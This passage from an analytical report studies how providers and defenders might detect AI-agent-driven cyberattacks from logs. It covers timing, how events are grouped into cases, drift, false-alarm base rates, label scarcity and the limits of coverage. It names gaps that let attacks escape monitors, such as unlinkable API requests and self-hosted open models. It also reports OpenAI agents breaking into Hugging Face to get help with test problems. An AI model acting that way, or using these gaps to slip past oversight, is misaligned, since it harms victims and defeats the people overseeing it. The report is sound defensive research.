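The independent evidence supports Netwrix on speed. Most of the ordinary bots in Reworr and Volkov's honeypot were as fast as the AI agents in their tests, so a short gap between steps is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of AI. The evidence on irregularity is mixed. Request timing almost perfectly separated Kang and colleagues' crawlers from their agents, which gives some support to Ballmer's view. However, crawlers aren't attack tools, and part of the difference in timing could come from the different work, since the crawlers only followed links while the agents filled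 in forms and clicked buttons.

Scripts can also have irregular timing. A scanner that waits for each machine to respond will leave short gaps between steps when machines respond and long ones when they don't. An agent's timing can look regular if it repeats similar tool calls and its model gives short replies of about the same length.

Timing is probably more useful when combined with the content of the commands. Most people can't read an error and type a new command within two seconds. If a retry that fast also fixes the specific mistake named in the error message, something must have processed the message. A script can do this for errors its programmer expected, so a close-fitting correction to an unusual error would be stronger evidence of an agent.

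When an analyst cannot see the commands, even a distinctive rhythm can have several explanations. The invented gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 36 seconds could come from an agent whose model reasoned at length before the last step, a person who stopped to read after a few short commands, or a script waiting for a machine that never responded. If the log showed that the previous command finished within a second, the analyst could discount the unresponsive machine, but either an agent or a person could still have caused the pause.

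## Why is live agent traffic harder to monitor than recorded sessions are to classify?

An analyst with a recorded session can see the whole trace, look for missing events and try several methods on it. A live monitor has to score a trace that is still growing, often before it is clear which events belong to it. Wang and colleagues compare 47 studies that mine agent logs, for example to find anomalies or diagnose failures. Only 9 of the 47 methods can give their main result while the agent is running. Anomaly detection is the task closest to spotting an attack, and 4 of the 9 methods for it can do this.

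### Which events belong together

A monitor must define a case before it can build a trace, and an agent's work can be divided into cases in several ways. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, describes three nested units. A session holds the agent's accumulated context and contains requests, each of which begins with something the user asks for. The agent answers a request in steps, each made up of one call to the model and any tool calls that follow. If each request is a case, the trace contains one human input followed by the agent's work, whereas a trace of the whole session also shows how often the user came back.

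One job can span several sessions. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) groups all the sessions in which Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, worked on the same issue, which is possible because GitHub ties those sessions to one proposed code change. An attack campaign has no such identifier, so an analyst would have to infer the connection from shared targets, tools or credentials.

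One job can also split into many traces. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), coding agents that could start helper agents created an average of 6.69 per easy task and 15.84 per hard task. One benchmark accounted for 14.6 percent of the hard tasks but 62.9 percent of their helpers, so the other hard tasks probably averaged about seven each. Even at that rate, treating each helper as a separate case would break an ordinary programming job into half a dozen fragments. Wang and colleagues warn that some problems arise only in the exchanges between agents, and a method that scores each agent separately can miss them.

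Even a provider may be unable to group the requests it receives. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports "no reliable way" to link separate requests to the company's programming interface into agent sessions. The researchers therefore studied that traffic one tool call at a time and could not reconstruct longer sequences. They could follow complete sessions only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Most of the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude Code, but sequence methods would have little data to analyze when customers build their own harnesses.

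Object-centric event logs remove the need to choose a single case in advance. Each event can belong to several objects of different types, such as an account, an agent and a credential. In this invented log, two accounts take part in the same activity:

| Time | Activity | Account | Agent | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | find credential | A | 1 | K |
| 10:01 | read file | A | 2 | – |
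| 10:04 | log in | B | 3 | K |

Grouping the events by account gives ⟨find credential, read file⟩ and ⟨log in⟩, which look unrelated, but grouping them by credential gives ⟨find credential, log in⟩, which shows that the login used the credential found earlier. In the Hugging Face breach, messages on the agents' shared board could serve as objects in the same way, linking the agent that posted a finding to the agents that used it.

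This works only if the log contains the link. If accounts A and B belong to customers of different companies, neither company sees both events. Yang and colleagues say that an event log's representation should show uncertainties such as contested case boundaries and incomplete relations between objects. Shared objects can also connect unrelated work, since thousands of customers may use the same public code library.

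Most of the discovery and conformance methods described earlier still need one trace per case, so an analyst has to flatten the object-centric log before using them. This can distort the counts. If an event involves three machines and the analyst chooses the machine as the case, the event appears in three traces, and a directly-follows graph counts it three times.

### The same name for different actions

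After each event is assigned to a case, it needs an activity name. Software can convert logs from different harnesses into a common format, but Wang and colleagues found that events in the same format can still mean different things. Suppose one harness records "delete file" when the model requests the deletion, and another records it when the deletion is finished. The two events look identical after conversion, but the first may describe a request that the user refused.

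Conversion rules need updating whenever a new harness appears or an old one changes its tools. A language model can convert unfamiliar records without a handwritten rule, and one prototype in the survey, FOAP, does this as events arrive. In tests of FOAP, more varied events could lower the success rate, while complex events and many simultaneous ones made it slower. Live traffic from many customers would be varied and complex, with many simultaneous events.

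Using a model to name events also adds variation. Wang and colleagues note that the same record can yield different event boundaries and labels depending on how the analyst configures the model. Two traces could then differ even though the agents did the same thing.

The survey proposes shared definitions for basic concepts such as a tool call, a message or a handover between agents, with version numbers so analysts know which definition applies. This would help companies that want others to be able to read their logs. It would help less with a victim's log, where the analyst must infer what an unknown harness was doing from its effects.

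### Missing and late events

Agent logs usually cover a single agent's actions well, but Wang and colleagues found that the logs record exchanges between agents less consistently. If evidence was not logged, later analysis cannot faithfully recover it.

A missing event changes both the order and the timing of a trace. The bug-fix example at the start had the trace ⟨list files, read file, apply patch, run tests⟩, with gaps of 3, 9 and 2 seconds. If "read file" is missing from the log, the trace becomes ⟨list files, apply patch, run tests⟩ and the first gap becomes 12 seconds. The agent then appears to have patched a file without reading it, and to have paused for 12 seconds when its longest pause was 9.

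In live traffic, a late event looks the same as a missing one. A monitor can wait for the event, which delays any response, or score the incomplete trace and correct the score later.

Yang and colleagues point out that missing events are informative, because people, software settings and company policies all influence what a log leaves out. A conformance checker could therefore keep reporting the same violation when the real cause is a tool that never logs approvals.

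### Changing models, harnesses and users

A monitor compares new traffic with past examples, which can become outdated quickly. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested several models using nearly the same sentence to permit them to start helper agents. Claude Opus 5.5 started helpers in every run on the hard tasks but seldom on easier ones. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never started any on the two tasks they attempted. A customer who switched from Grok to Opus could suddenly show parallel activity while doing the same work as before. Parallel activity is also the feature that public accounts of AI-orchestrated attacks report most often.

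An agent's timing can change even if its model stays the same. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, writes 2.5 times as quickly as the normal mode. Changing the harness can have a larger effect, since classifiers trained on browsing agents in one harness did little better than guessing in another.

The users also change. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and its longest uninterrupted stretches of work, which had been growing for months, became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests the new users may be part of the reason. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest internal users of the coding agent Codex increased their daily running time by nearly 88 percent after April 7, 2026. A threshold set in early April to flag the most active 1 percent would have flagged many more people by June.

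Providers can recalibrate a monitor on recent traffic, but if that traffic includes undetected attacks, a slow rise in attacks would become part of the baseline. Yang and colleagues write that people change their behavior once an organization acts on what it learns from a log, so later logs no longer resemble the one used to build the model. Attackers can change their behavior too.

### Legitimate agents also work fast and alone

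Long chains of fast, unsupervised steps are now a normal part of programming. The available figures measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Time from when Claude starts working until it stops | Median about 45 seconds; in early January 2026, 1 turn in 1,000 exceeded 45 minutes |
| *The Shift to Agentic AI* | Codex running time per employee at OpenAI on June 11, 2026 | Median 2.5 hours |
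| Microsoft Research | Share of model calls in GitHub Copilot that the agent started | 87 percent |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool calls in the researchers' own coding sessions | About 430,000 in 4,300 sessions |

The Codex figure adds up the time of overlapping turns, so a user who runs several agents at once can exceed 24 hours in a day. It covers staff at the company that makes Codex, and outside customers used the tool far less. The Microsoft figure comes from *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post summarizing the company's study of 13.5 million Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. The sessions included 774.7 million tool calls, or about 57 each. Zhu and colleagues' sessions averaged 100 tool calls.

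Task size and agent run time are different measures. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70 percent of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour, but the agent may have finished it in minutes.

A lack of human approval isn't unusual either. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. They tend to watch and step in when something goes wrong, much as GTG-1002's operators supervised their attack.

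In Anthropic's API data, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls for simple tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, which suggests that close supervision becomes less common as work gets harder. Claude judged whether a person was involved and sometimes reported one who wasn't there, so the true shares are probably lower.

Authorized security tests are the hardest legitimate activity to separate from attacks. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, then grouped similar calls. One of the most autonomous groups, with an autonomy score of 8.3, involved gaining higher privileges and stealing credentials in what appeared to be simulated attacks. The researchers believe many of the riskiest groups were security evaluations, but their classification doesn't distinguish evaluations from real use.

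Attackers and authorized testers may use the same agent framework. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found attackers using agent frameworks that developers had originally built for authorized testing. Even a confirmed test can turn into an attack, as OpenAI's tests did in the Hugging Face breach.

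### One true alert in a thousand

Because legitimate sessions are so common, even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one session in 100,000 belongs to an AI-orchestrated attack, and that a monitor detects 99 percent of these sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. All three numbers are assumptions. For 100,000 sessions, they give:

| | Sessions | Alerts |
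|---|---|---|
| AI-orchestrated attack | 1 | 0.99 |
| Everything else | 99,999 | 999.99 |

About one alert in 1,000 is correct (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 999.99)). Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would hardly change this, because nearly all the alerts are false alarms.

The same assumptions, applied to as many sessions as Copilot handled in that June week, give 135 attack sessions and about 135,000 false alerts. At ten minutes per alert, review would take 22,500 hours, a week's work for more than 560 people.

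For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent, a thousandth of the assumed rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n legitimate sessions, the 95 percent upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so confirming a rate of 0.001 percent would take about 300,000 sessions that researchers knew to be legitimate. *FP-Agent* had 546 sessions from people. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in any of them, the test would only show that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.55 percent.

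A much larger share of alerts is correct if the monitor examines only sessions that are already suspicious. Suppose a provider's other checks pick out 10,000 sessions, of which 100 belong to orchestrated attacks. The same monitor would raise 99 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Sequence and timing methods are therefore much more promising for ranking suspicious accounts than for searching all traffic.

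That calculation assumes the monitor makes mistakes as rarely in the suspicious group as elsewhere. If the earlier checks select sessions partly because they are long and fast, the group will contain many busy coding agents, and a timing monitor would wrongly flag more than 1 percent of them. Attacks that the earlier checks miss would never reach the monitor.

The choice of case also affects these rates. A monitor has 50 chances to detect a campaign that spans 50 sessions, but it also has 50 chances to raise a false alarm on an account with 50 legitimate sessions.

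### Why labels are scarce

No measured rate of AI-orchestrated attacks appears to be public, and existing records make one difficult to calculate. A practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams don't record AI involvement. Their incident records could therefore supply examples of attacks, but not ones labeled as human-driven or AI-orchestrated.

Providers can label accounts by whether they have been banned. A ban means that investigators found evidence of misuse, but an account that is still active may be legitimate or may have escaped notice. A classifier trained on these labels will treat undetected attackers as examples of normal use. It may also learn to find mainly the kinds of attack that the provider already catches.

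Bollinger and colleagues recommend that security teams start recording whether an attack shows behavior associated with AI. These records would add data, but they couldn't be used to test whether the behavior indicates AI. If a team labels an intrusion "AI" because it was fast and continuous, researchers using those labels will find that AI intrusions are fast and continuous. Independent confirmation that AI was involved, such as OpenAI gave in the Hugging Face breach, avoids this circularity.

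### A proposed set of behavioral signatures

Bollinger and colleagues propose three signatures for telling an AI that acts on its own from a person misusing one. They rate each by how reliably an analyst could detect it:

| Signature | Examples | Rated feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous activity; no human-like pauses | Low |
| Decisions | One actor carries out the whole attack alone; strange choices that no person would make | Medium |
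| Output | Far more work than the task needs; great skill applied to a trivial goal | High |

The ratings are based on the literature and interviews with three experts. Bollinger and colleagues describe the framework as untested, so a "high" rating is an opinion about feasibility, not a detection rate.

All three experts doubted the timing signature. One argued that an agent with no deadline might work at a pace similar to a person's. The experts saw almost no difference in individual decisions, such as how to respond to a blocked connection, but they expected differences to appear over a whole attack. For example, human attackers often buy stolen credentials or share infrastructure, while an AI could do everything itself.

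The experts agreed that output was the most reliable sign. One said that a person disguising code might disguise a single function and rename a few variables, while an AI might disguise the entire program. This is plausible because an AI doesn't get tired, but in Lin, Jones and colleagues' network test, the best professionals pursued a weakness further than the AI agent did.

Judging whether an attacker's skill is out of proportion to the goal requires knowing the goal. Another of the experts said that only behavior can be observed, not goals. The Hugging Face breach, which happened a month after Bollinger and colleagues published their report, is a good example of such a mismatch, since agents broke into a company for help with test problems. But the motive became clear only after OpenAI investigated its own models. From the victim's logs alone, the intrusion could have looked like ordinary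 espionage.

The framework is also meant for AI systems that have escaped human control. In most of the campaigns Anthropic describes, people chose the targets and an agent did much of the work. Such a campaign could show an agent's thoroughness along with a human goal and purchased credentials, in which case the three signatures would conflict.

Bollinger and colleagues recommend applying the signatures through anomaly detection, which learns what is normal and flags everything else. Another interviewee, an AI security engineer who had worked in threat detection, described years of attempts to do this automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that." In the engineer's experience, hand-written rules for known threats had worked better. Such rules require confirmed examples, which are scarce for AI-orchestrated attacks.

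### Coverage, retention and privacy

A provider can monitor only the traffic that reaches it. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to agent frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." When attackers run open models themselves, no provider has a log of the traffic. Providers can log resold access, but the log may mix the work of many unrelated customers who share the reseller's account.

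These gaps also bias the data. A provider can catch only attackers who used its service, and they may behave differently from attackers who use open models. A monitor that works well on a provider's banned accounts could therefore perform worse on the attacks that victims see.

A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that the most reliable method available was to watch for network traffic to the companies that run AI models. An organization can do this without reading any prompts. This would reveal an agent whose harness runs on one of the organization's machines, but it would also flag every employee who uses a coding agent. If the harness runs on the attacker's machine, the victim's network carries only the commands and their results.

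How long companies keep their logs matters because some campaigns last for weeks. If a provider deleted logs after 30 days, an analyst at the end of a six-week campaign would find no record of how it began. Bollinger and colleagues note that the technical literature describes which traces agents can leave, but not how many of those traces survive in practice or for how long.

Privacy protection often removes the details that sequence analysis needs. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), the researchers removed prompts, tool inputs and agent output from the *TraceLab* data before releasing it. Users of that release can study timing and tool names, but can't relabel a shell command by what it did. *AgentLogs* itself contains 28.5 million tool calls with their inputs and results, nearly all from GitHub's own coding agent. It is a rich source on legitimate work, including failed sessions, but covers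 no other kind of activity.

In the autonomy study, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the conversations, and their system excluded any group with too few tool calls or customers. This protects individual customers, but it would also hide an attack method that only one customer used. Anthropic's threat investigators, however, do examine individual accounts.

Yang and colleagues point to methods that let several organizations mine their logs jointly without pooling the raw records. In principle, this could help trace a campaign across several providers, but the participants would still need to agree on what the logged events mean and who may act on the results.

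### What Anthropic says it monitors

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was developing signals for "multistep autonomous execution", an AI's decisions to change direction during an attack, and operations in which the model uses external tools. These signals are meant to capture what ATT&CK techniques leave out.

Anthropic already had automatic checks on its most capable models to block individual requests for prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware. It was also expanding its classifiers and its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, to catch techniques common among high-risk accounts. Security professionals can apply to a verification program that lets them continue work that both attackers and defenders do. This program handles legitimate security testing better than any sequence method could, because it uses information about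 who the customer is.

Checks on single requests can stop an obviously harmful step, but they are less suited to a campaign like GTG-1002, which combined mostly ordinary steps. A signal for multistep execution would have to link requests, and only four months earlier Anthropic's researchers had no reliable way to do that for its API. Guru and colleagues don't explain how the new signals would link requests.

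They also give no detection or false-alarm rates for the existing safeguards or the planned signals, so outsiders can't replace the assumed numbers in the base-rate calculation with real ones. To be useful, a published rate would need a stated unit, such as per call or per session. In the Copilot data, a session averaged about 56 calls to the model. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of calls, and its errors were independent, a legitimate session of that length would have a 43 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁶).
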